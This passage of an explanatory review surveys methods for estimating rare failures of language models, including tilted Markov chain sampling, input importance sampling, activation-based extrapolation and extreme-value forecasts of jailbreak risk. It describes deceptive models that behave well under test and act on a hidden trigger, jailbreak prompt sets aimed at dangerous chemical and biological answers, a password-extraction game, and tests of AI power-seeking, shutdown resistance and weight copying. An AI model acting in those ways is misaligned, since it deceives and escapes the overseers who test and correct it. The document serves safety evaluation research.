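For example, if $b=0.5$, the chain has about a 37% chance of keeping a new answer that scores two points lower than the current one. The rule in step 3 assumes that all outputs have the same length, as in the paper's experiments.

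The target model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because it writes the new endings. Dorman and colleagues therefore argue that a tester could use the method on a commercial model without its weights or token probabilities. The service would still have to continue a prefix that the tester supplies.

The chain is guaranteed to sample from the tilted distribution only in the long run. Early samples depend on the starting answer, and neighbouring samples are similar because they often share most of their text. The estimates approach the true value as the chain gets longer, but they have some bias after a limited number of steps.

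### Combining several tilted runs

To recover the original probabilities, the tester has to undo the tilt, but $Z(b)$ is unknown. The tester solves this by running chains with overlapping scores at several tilt strengths.

Suppose outputs can score 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001. A thousand plain samples will contain about ten outputs that score 1, but probably none that score 2. A second run with $e^b=100$ multiplies the relative frequency of each output by 100 for every point it scores, so all three scores appear about equally often. This run favours a score of 2 over a score of 1 by a factor of 100, so without the bias a score of 2 is about a hundredth as common as a score of 1. In the plain samples, a score of 1 has a probability of about 0.01, so the tester can estimate the probability of a score of 2 as about 0.0001 without knowing $Z(b)$.

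Dorman and colleagues do this for all the runs at once with a standard method from chemistry, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. If a share $a_j$ of all samples comes from the run with strength $b_j$, each sample gets the weight

$$w(y)=\frac{1}{\sum_j a_j\,e^{b_j\phi(y)}/Z(b_j)}.$$

The values of $Z$ are also weighted averages over the samples, so a program adjusts them until they agree with the weights. (The paper gives the share as one divided by the number of samples in the run. This must be a slip, because the shares have to add up to 1.)

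The runs include ordinary samples from the target model, for which $b=0$ and $Z=1$. These made up about 3% of the samples in the main experiment, so no weight could exceed about 35. Mixing whole outputs from the target model into a steered proposal limits the weights in the same way.

### Results for hard-to-read children's stories

The experiments used TinyStories-8M, an even smaller version of the story model, to generate 100-token continuations of the same rhinoceros prompt. One score was a standard readability index that increases with word and sentence length. A value of 14 corresponds to text for university students, so very high values are a kind of failure for a model trained on children's stories. The other score was the log-probability of the continuation.

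Dorman and colleagues ran chains with ten tilts towards high scores and ten towards low scores, increasing the strength gradually so that each stage began close to its target distribution. They discarded the first 10% of each stage and any strength at which parallel chains differed too much. This produced about 8 million continuations for each score. For comparison, they drew about 4.2 million plain samples, which required a similar number of tokens because each chain step rewrites only about half the text.

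The chains reached scores that never appeared among the plain samples and gave much narrower confidence intervals for rare scores. The summary for general readers on the paper's conference page gives an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion, or $10^{-14}$, for some of the sampled properties. The plain samples can be used to check estimates only down to about $10^{-6}$, so the lowest estimates are about eight orders of magnitude below any that can be checked directly.

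The paper's error analysis also suggests caution. Dorman and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the chains with replacement and recalculating the estimates. This measures how much the chains differ from each other, so the intervals will still be narrow if all the chains miss the same kind of output. They also compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from the first half of each stage, and some estimates for the rarest scores changed by almost as much as their final value. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially with longer chains.

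Many of the least readable sampled stories kept repeating a syllable, including one about a friend "named Trurururu". The model gave these texts a high probability, although nothing like them appears in ordinary children's stories. A developer could therefore check for repeated tokens, which takes little compute, and stop such an answer before it is complete.

### When the chain gets stuck

Strongly tilted chains also often got stuck on the repetitive stories. Almost any new ending was ordinary text with a much lower score, so the sampler kept rejecting it.

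Openings are especially hard to change. In a 100-token answer, a random cut replaces the fifth token only about 5% of the time. When it does, it also discards nearly everything that gave the answer its high score. This could be a serious weakness for safety tests. If some harmful answers begin bluntly and others begin with a warning, a chain that has found the first kind could reach the second only by generating a complete answer of that kind in a single step. Dorman and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, running chains of different strengths in parallel and swapping answers between them, or using models that can rewrite the middle of a text.

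The method also needs a score that increases gradually as answers get closer to the event. If the score is a judge's yes or no, every harmless answer scores the same, so the chain accepts all changes between harmless answers, whether or not they bring it closer to the event. A tester would need a substitute score, such as a count of suspicious words, which would help only if it rose before the failure occurred.

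Yang and colleagues tested the Markov chain method on their token events, which have precise reference values. They gave it 1.38 times the compute of an Iterative Unalignment estimate, including training. The chain gave accurate estimates for moderately rare tokens but recorded no hits for events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. They attribute the lack of hits to the chain's small changes, which make it hard to find isolated forms of the event.

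The small budget also helps explain the result. Based on the computation they reported for ten-token outputs, it was equivalent to only about 95,000 plain samples, which would usually miss an event much rarer than $10^{-5}$. The chain therefore seems to have reached outputs no rarer than plain sampling would have. But Dorman and colleagues generated more than 80 times as many continuations in their experiment, so this test doesn't show how well the method would do on rare tokens with that larger budget.

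## How are failures estimated when the rarity lies in the input?

When a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a failure can be rare only because few inputs trigger it. A tester can estimate how common those inputs are by searching for some and reweighting them to correct for the search's bias. The tester can also record the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to cases that never came up. In the first comparison, on small models, searching gave better estimates. In a later comparison that scored the raw estimates, extrapolation did better.

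### Random inputs and a fixed answer

Wu and Hilton chose a version of the problem that is simple enough to check. An input $x$ comes from a known distribution $D$, and the model $M$ responds with its most probable next token. Each input's query risk is therefore either 0 or 1, and the unknown is the share of inputs that produce a chosen token $t$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t].$$

The experiments used three models, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The eight input distributions included random hexadecimal characters, random English words, Python fragments ending in a colon, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals. Each position in an input was independent of the others. Parulekar and Liu (2026) later reused these models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

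For each distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They got the reference values by running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each method could use only about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. With that budget, plain sampling would find an event of probability $10^{-5}$ about half the time, and one of probability $10^{-9}$ about once in 15,000 full-budget attempts.

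### Searching for inputs

Both search methods use importance sampling, with a proposal that generates inputs instead of answers. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did the work, gives the formulas in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probabilities at each position separately. If $p_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the proposal uses

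$$q_i(v)\propto p_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T}.$$

The score $s_i(v)$ estimates how much putting $v$ at position $i$ raises the model's raw score for the target token. It comes from averaging the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, over many inputs. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly these scores affect the proposal. For example, if a token has a probability of 1% and its score is $2T$ higher than every alternative's, the proposal raises its probability to about 7%.

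ITGIS works badly when the output depends on combinations of tokens. Suppose the model outputs $t$ only if the last two input tokens match, and each could be any of 1,000 tokens. ITGIS can make matches common only by making a particular token common at both positions. The proposal then rarely produces the other 999 kinds of match, which is again under-coverage.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input at once. If $M_t(x)$ is the raw score that the model gives to the target token, its proposal is

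$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

A Markov chain samples from this distribution. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. Dorman and colleagues tilt the distribution of complete answers in the same way. MHIS can favour matching pairs in general, but must find them by changing one token at a time.

### Extrapolating from activations

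The other two methods never need to find an input that produces the target token. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler one. For each of many random inputs, it records how far the target token's raw score falls below the highest score. It then treats these gaps as a bell curve and calculates the probability that the gap closes. If the target token is 10 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 2, it needs a deviation of five standard deviations to win. A bell curve gives that a probability of about $3\times10^{-7}$. (Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula with a similar tail.)

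Estimates like this are very sensitive to the shape of the curve. If the standard deviation were 2.1 instead of 2, the probability would be more than three times as high. Real scores also may not follow a bell curve that far from the average.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations just before the model converts them into token scores. It works as follows.

1. Record the activations for $n$ random inputs, and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This rescaling is called whitening.
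2. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the model output $t$.
3. Split each recorded activation into a part $a$ along that vector and a remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations that produce $t$.

With 65,536 recorded activations, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. After sorting the $a$ parts, the program can work out which ones would succeed with each $b$, so it doesn't have to check each combination.

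Suppose the model outputs $t$ only when $a$ and $b$ are both extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. The recorded sample would contain six or seven extreme values of each, but probably none from the same input. Combining values from different inputs gives the correct answer of $10^{-8}$ if $a$ and $b$ are independent. But whitening only removes correlation, and two uncorrelated quantities can still tend to be extreme together. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if $a$ and $b$ are never extreme together, to $10^{-4}$, if they always are.

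### Why searching won the first comparison

Wu and Hilton measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss. If $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

$$r-\ln r-1.$$

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, while one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. (The summary's footnote inverts the fraction, which would swap these losses.) An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore converted every estimate $x$ to $ax^c+b$ before scoring it, fitting the constants to the reference values.

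Both search methods had lower losses than QLD, which had a lower loss than GLD. GLD did barely better than reporting the best single constant for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent. Performance varied a lot between input distributions.

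Searching probably did better because failing inputs were fairly easy to find, as the models were tiny and their gradients helped identify which tokens to change. Extra samples also reduce the error of importance sampling, but they can't remove the error from QLD's independence assumption. The conversion to $ax^c+b$ helped too, because it replaced every zero with a sensible positive value.

These tests leave out much of what makes real failures hard to estimate. A developer worried about one particular token could block it, but serious failures may involve long answers or several actions. Real queries also aren't sequences of independent random tokens. Wu and Hilton didn't try stronger samplers such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, because they were more interested in developing activation methods.

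### Why avoid searching for a failing input?

Interest in these estimates comes from their possible use in training. In adversarial training, a team searches for inputs that make the model fail, then trains it to behave well on them. This directly addresses only the failures the team finds. If an estimate of the failure probability changes smoothly with the model's weights, a developer could instead adjust the weights to lower the estimate.

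Minimising an importance sampling estimate of the failure probability is essentially adversarial training, because only failing inputs contribute to the estimate. Minimising an activation estimate could reduce the probability of a failure that no one has ever seen.

Some failing inputs may be impossible to find in practice. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 value of its input, and one value is harmful. No known method can find an input that gives a chosen value, so a search would find no failures and give an estimate of zero. But treating the output as random gives a reasonable estimate of $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

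These researchers worry most about a deceptive model, which behaves well whenever it might be in a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases than only observing its outputs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a rough estimate could be enough to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one. A deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and attempt a catastrophic action. Even if this happened only once in a trillion tests, a harmless model would be far less likely to carry out such a complicated action by accident. The argument requires a detector with some chance of recognising the catastrophic action, and an input distribution that gives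 the trigger some probability.

The same essay illustrates how testers might estimate the probability of a behaviour without an example of it. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only when an action is extreme in 20 different ways at once. If a tester finds an internal feature that causes each one, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, multiplying the probabilities gives $10^{-40}$. No search could confirm this figure. It also depends heavily on the features being independent. If they always occurred together, the detector would raise an alarm on 1% of inputs.

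### Following the activations layer by layer

The Alignment Research Center proposes making such estimates systematically by tracking the distribution of activations through the network, with the detector treated as extra layers at the end. The tester starts with the input distribution, approximates the distribution after each layer, and estimates the failure probability from the last one.

The simplest version represents each distribution by a multivariate bell curve, which requires only the averages and covariances of the activations. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if an activation follows a standard bell curve before ReLU, it has an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34 afterwards. The method approximates the true distribution after ReLU with a bell curve that has the same average and variance. About a quarter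 of this curve lies below zero, although ReLU never outputs a negative number.

Another version describes activations as sums of independent features, each active to a varying degree. But features chosen to describe typical activations well may not include one that matters only in catastrophes. Finding a better criterion for choosing features was still an open problem.

The essay also describes two deeper flaws. The first is that each layer's approximation discards information about how the network computed its activations. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and checks whether the results match. The results always match, but if the function is too complicated for the approximation to capture, the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates the chance of a match at 50%.

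The second flaw concerns combinations of activations that no input can produce. If the approximation includes them, it can predict failures that never happen, for instance in a network that checks whether its own activations are consistent. If it excludes them, it can give a positive probability only when some real input fails. Suppose a network has $N$ possible inputs and, as far as anyone can tell, there is an even chance that exactly one of them fails; otherwise none do. A sensible estimate of the failure probability is $1/(2N)$, but a method restricted to real inputs would usually have to report zero.

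No method can be accurate for every network, because the general problem is at least as hard as some problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. One of these is counting the assignments of true and false that satisfy a logical formula made of many three-part conditions. A random assignment satisfies each condition with probability $7/8$. For the essay's example, a formula with three conditions, assuming independence gives an estimate of $(7/8)^3$, or 67%, while the true share is 62.5%. This approximation works well on average for random formulas, but it could be badly wrong for a designed one. A trained network is designed in a similar sense, so the Alignment Research Center hopes to use information from the training process to improve the estimates.

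The essay is a research proposal, and it reports that these methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

### Better than sampling in random networks

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. (Gabriel Wu, who worked with Hilton on the earlier paper, is a different person.) The task was to estimate the average output of one particular network with random weights over random inputs, without running any inputs through it.

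Their method tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution differs from a bell curve, so they can correct errors like the one in the ReLU example. The corrections are small in wide networks because each activation is a sum of many contributions, and such sums tend to follow something close to a bell curve.

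Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth and large width $n$, their method reaches a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ in a number of operations proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for plain sampling. The proof assumes that the functions between layers are polynomials and that the required error is fairly small. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

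They also tested their method on rare events, in which an activation in the last hidden layer of a network with four hidden layers exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples, the method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities near $2\times10^{-6}$, where that many plain samples would have about a 1% chance of including a hit. It outperformed every other method they tried down to probabilities of about $2\times10^{-8}$.

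Because these estimates change smoothly with the weights, Wu and colleagues could also use them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, without sampling any inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the lower efficiency may be because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training gradually changes the weights.

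This is also the main obstacle to using the method on a language model. Training gives the weights structure that a calculation designed for random weights will miss. The method also needs a mathematical description of the input distribution, which isn't available for the messages people send to a chatbot. The efficiency figures all count arithmetic operations, but the current program spends most of its running time on other steps.

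### Scoring an estimate of zero

Parulekar and Liu point out that the conversion Wu and Hilton applied before scoring takes its constants from the reference values, which a tester with a real model wouldn't have. The published losses therefore measure the error of corrected estimates that no tester could produce.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero, so it can score the raw estimates. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

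$$q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^p\frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents the loss from becoming infinite, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates. At $\alpha=1.5$ the two count almost equally. At $\alpha=2$ the loss is almost the same as the Itakura–Saito loss, except for estimates very close to zero. The losses below are for a true probability of $10^{-8}$ and the paper's values of $\varepsilon$.

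| Estimate | Itakura–Saito | New loss, $\alpha=1.5$ | New loss, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 0 | infinite | 103 | about 30,000 |

At $\alpha=1.5$, missing this event completely is as bad as overestimating its probability by a factor of about 2,900. This factor depends on $\varepsilon$, which the evaluator chooses. Parulekar and Liu varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude and found that the ranking of the two best methods was mostly stable.

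### Splitting in activation space

A new estimator, GA-AMLS, applies adaptive multilevel splitting, a standard rare-event technique, to activations. The technique breaks one very small probability into a series of larger ones.

1. Record the final-layer activations for 65,536 random inputs, whiten them, and describe them by a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve.
2. Start with 2,000 of these activations. Score each by how far the target token is ahead of its strongest competitor, which is a negative number unless the target wins.
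3. Set a threshold that 40% of the activations reach. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, and reject any step that would take it below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero. Multiply the shares that survived each round.

Estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 rounds, since $0.4^{23}$ is about $7\times10^{-10}$. Like Weighted Ensemble, the method copies promising cases, but it works on activations instead of unfinished answers.

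Parulekar and Liu compared it with three of the older methods on the same models and input distributions. They also fixed a mistake in the published QLD program, which improved its results. The table gives average losses, where lower is better.

| Loss and model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1.5$, one layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| $\alpha=1.5$, two layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
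| $\alpha=1.5$, four layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| $\alpha=2$, one layer | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| $\alpha=2$, two layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| $\alpha=2$, four layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Both search methods now do much worse than QLD, mainly because they often found no input that produced the target token and returned zero. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Wu and Hilton's conversion removed the zeros and could also correct a consistent bias. Their comparison therefore measured how much information the estimates contained, while the new one measures how wrong a tester would be if they used the estimates without converting them.

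GA-AMLS has the lowest losses when both kinds of error count equally. QLD has the lowest losses when underestimates count more, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Neither method is accurate in absolute terms. If every estimate were wrong by the same factor, a loss of 17 at $\alpha=1.5$ would mean a factor of about 110, and a loss of 67 would mean a factor of nearly 1,300. The averages are sensitive to a few very bad estimates. In the two-layer model, GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie only because of the hexadecimal inputs. Without those inputs, the average loss is about 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

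Those bad estimates seem to come from the distribution that GA-AMLS fits to the activations. Parulekar and Liu repeated the hexadecimal test for 12 tokens, varying the tails of this distribution. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the default tails only one was, and with even heavier tails none were. When the true probability is unknown, a tester can't check which tail is right, because the recorded activations contain few or no examples that far out. The method may also count extreme activations that no actual text would produce.

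Noise in the reference values also affects the comparison. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, so the reference has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at $\alpha=1.5$. GA-AMLS had its largest advantage on rare tokens, while QLD did better in the two larger models on tokens more common than about $5\times10^{-7}$.

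GA-AMLS also takes much more computation. An estimate for one token in the two-layer model took about 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. GA-AMLS used more than 100 times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS. If ITGIS used its full budget of 65,536 model runs, the computation GA-AMLS used would be enough to draw more than seven million plain samples. With that many samples, one could measure a probability of $10^{-5}$ to within about 12%, so GA-AMLS is worth using only towards the rarer end of the range.

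## Can failures never seen in testing be forecast?

Researchers can forecast failures that never appeared in a test, as long as later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among tens of thousands, and their predictions were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Their method extends a trend beyond the data, so it can fail badly if the trend changes or if users send a kind of query that the test didn't include.

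### From a small test to a large deployment

Suppose a developer tests $m$ queries and expects users to send a much larger number, $n$. If every test answer is harmless, counting failures gives an estimate of zero. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same test by measuring each query's risk of a harmful answer. Two queries that the model refuses may have risks of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-9}$, and the highest risks in the test give some indication of how high the risk will be for the worst of the $n$ queries.

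They forecast three quantities:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest query risk among the $n$ queries;
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose risk is above some threshold, such as 50%;
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer if each query gets one answer.

All three depend on how high the rarest query risks go. Let $r(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ reaches:

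$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[Q(x)\ge r(n)\big]=\frac1n.$$

A test of 1,000 queries gives rough values for $r(100)$ and $r(1{,}000)$, but $r(100{,}000)$ requires extrapolation. The forecast for the highest risk among $n$ queries is $r(n)$. This is a typical value, not an upper limit, because the actual highest risk exceeds it about 63% of the time.

### Fitting the tail

Extreme value theory studies the largest values in random samples. One of its main theorems is that, for many distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three standard shapes after suitable rescaling. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, each fixed increase in a value divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, so the logarithm of that chance falls in a straight line.

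Risks can't follow such a line because they can't exceed 1, so the method converts each risk to a score with no upper limit.

1. Measure the risk $Q$ of each test query and compute its score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln Q)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For the $i$-th highest, estimate the share $S$ of all queries that score at least as high as $i/m$.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

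$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

4. Set $S=1/n$ and solve for the score:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

5. Convert the score back to a risk, $r(n)=\exp(-e^{-\psi_n})$.

The slope $a$ is negative. (The original paper prints a minus sign before $b$ in step 4, which doesn't follow from the line in step 3. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the correct formula.)

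Jones and colleagues motivate the double logarithm by analogy with training, where a model's average log-loss tends to fall as a power of the computation used. Trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the logarithm of the highest probability might shrink in a similar way. This is only a suggestion, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a straight line. For example, Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the maximum of samples from a bell curve also approaches the Gumbel shape, although the logarithm of the bell curve's tail keeps bending downwards. The main evidence for the method is therefore its results.

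### A worked forecast

Suppose the highest risk among 1,000 test queries is $10^{-4}$ and the tenth highest is $10^{-8}$. Fitting the line to only these two points, for simplicity, gives $a\approx-3.32$ and $b\approx-14.28$.

| Number of queries $n$ | Score $\psi_n$ | Risk $r(n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | $10^{-8}$ |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | $10^{-4}$ |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
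| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent of the risk. If the developer samples one answer per test query, the chance of seeing any harmful answer is about one in 9,000. But if the risks of 100,000 queries follow this trend, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 36%.

The forecast is sensitive to a few test queries. If the highest risk in the test had been $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to 0.04%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

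### A fixed sentence in place of query risk

The main experiments covered 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that didn't refuse such requests wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract the answer. Jones and colleagues tested these prompts on four Anthropic models from 2024: two chat models and their base models.

Sampling enough answers to measure so many query risks would have taken too much computation, so the researchers mostly calculated the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the key information. This takes a single run of the model per prompt. In some tests they used only the probability of the sentence's most informative word, given the words before it. That probability is much higher, but it applies to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

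Producing the fixed sentence is a much narrower event than giving a harmful answer. If the model names the same two ingredients in the opposite order, the answer doesn't count. The probabilities can therefore be extremely small, and the paper's plots extend down to $10^{-40}$. The sentence's probability may also rank prompts differently from their true query risk. A prompt that asks for the instructions as a poem could be very risky and still have almost no chance of producing that sentence.

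### Accuracy of the forecasts

For comparison, Jones and colleagues used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and calculates the expected maximum from it. The paper gives the average errors in powers of ten, and the table converts them into factors.

| Quantity | Test queries | Deployment queries | Error, Gumbel method | Error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
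| Worst-query risk, full sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 47 times | 235 times |
| Behaviour frequency, key word | 100 to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk, full sentence | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 19 times | 330 times |

The log-normal method does worse because its curve is largely determined by ordinary queries, which provide little information about the worst ones. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimating this risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The underestimates also explain the large errors in behaviour frequency, since a curve that falls slightly too fast makes queries above a high threshold seem thousands of times rarer than they are.

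The Gumbel method's average error in forecasting worst-query risk fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to a factor of about 22 with 1,000. In the paper's main example, which used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

The claim of accuracy over three orders of magnitude needs some qualification. The longest forecast of worst-query risk went from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. Each question had only 100,000 prompts, enough for just one such split per model. The aggregate-risk tests reached 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts, so they could not include a query worse than the worst in that pool. Real deployments may be millions of times larger than a test, and nobody has checked forecasts over so large a range.

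### Forecasts from sampled answers

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues did sample complete answers. For each of 10,000 prompts, they drew 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where harmful answers were especially rare, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word anywhere. They then used tests of up to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among up to 10,000.

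The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Reporting the highest risk in the test was off by a factor of about three. When the worst risk rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the forecasts predicted this three times out of four.

These errors are much smaller than those for fixed sentences, partly because the risks were much larger. With 100 answers per prompt, the smallest non-zero estimate is 1%, so the experiment mostly shows that the method can predict when a fairly common failure becomes routine. The "true" worst risk is the largest of thousands of noisy estimates, which biases it upwards. A key word can also appear in an answer that gives no useful instructions.

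Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure the query risks. Angell and colleagues later developed such a method that uses steered models.

### Power-seeking and self-preservation

The same method can forecast misbehaviour that occurs without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. They then put 107 questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with two possible answers. One of the answers was to seek power, resist being switched off, or copy the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. One question was whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown for an update.

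Here the risk is the probability that the model chooses the bad option, which its token probabilities give directly. The average error in the worst risk was 0.05 for the Gumbel method and 0.12 for the log-normal one. In the more relevant cases, where no system prompt in the test made the bad option more likely than the good one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the Gumbel method's advantage was smaller. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure.

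The paper acknowledges that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

### Why forecasts tend to be too high

Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be too high, and that the excess grew the further they extrapolated. They saw this when they used forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write attack prompts. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

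Schwarzer and Niekum show that much of this excess comes from the fitting procedure and would occur even if the tail were perfectly straight. This is partly because the ten highest scores are noisy, which tends to make the fitted line too shallow. A shallower line reaches $1/n$ at a higher score, so the forecast score is too high.

For a straight tail with true slope $a$, they calculate the average excess relative to $\psi_n$ as a multiple of $1/|a|$. The multiple is 1.37 when the deployment is ten times larger than the test, 2.10 at a hundred times and 2.84 at a thousand times. A simulation with a million trials at each size confirmed these values. In the worked example, the true risk $r(100{,}000)$ is 10%, but the average forecast score from ten points corresponds to a risk of about 29%.

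This error makthe forecast too high, which is the safer direction, but curvature can add to the error or cancel it. If the risks approach a ceiling, the line continues past it and the forecast is much too high. If high risks become rare more slowly than the line predicts, the forecast may be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such patterns in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They used 5,000 conversations to forecast the maximum among 50,000. On average, the forecasts were too high for four measures, including reply length and toxicity, and too low for a fifth, so no single correction would suit all real tails. None of the five measures was the query risk of a serious failure.

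### When the test misses a kind of query

The most dangerous error occurs when a rare kind of query is much riskier than the others. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses an unusually effective jailbreak. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain five on average. More generally, if such queries make up a share $\epsilon$ of the total, the chance that the test misses them all and the deployment contains at least one is

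$$(1-\epsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^n\big],$$

which is about 94% in this example. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary queries. They may lie on a perfect line, and that line has nothing to do with the queries that will cause most of the harm. This is the same difficulty as under-coverage, but in the inputs instead of the outputs.

Schwarzer and Niekum try to reduce the problem by changing the model. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set, make a forecast from the test set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce

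$$\sum_j w_j\,(\hat\psi_j-\psi_j)^2,$$

where $\hat\psi_j$ is the forecast for the $j$-th highest score in the deployment set, $\psi_j$ is the actual score, and the weights $w_j$ give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. Minimising this sum alone often increased the risks, since a model that fails everywhere is also predictable. They therefore blocked the parts of each update that would directly push a prompt's risk up.

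The main test was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, has to keep a one-word password secret. The risk of a prompt is the probability that the reply begins with the password. Only about 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while the deployment set of 891 usually contained a few. On passwords not used in training, the training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold. The typical error fell roughly from a factor of more than 50 to a factor of less than 2. Ordinary training against leaks and a simple correction to the forecasts each reduced the squared error less than 20-fold.

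Both kinds of training also lowered the worst prompt's leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes an accurate forecast unnecessary. But on the paper's measure, the new training changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much as the other kind did.

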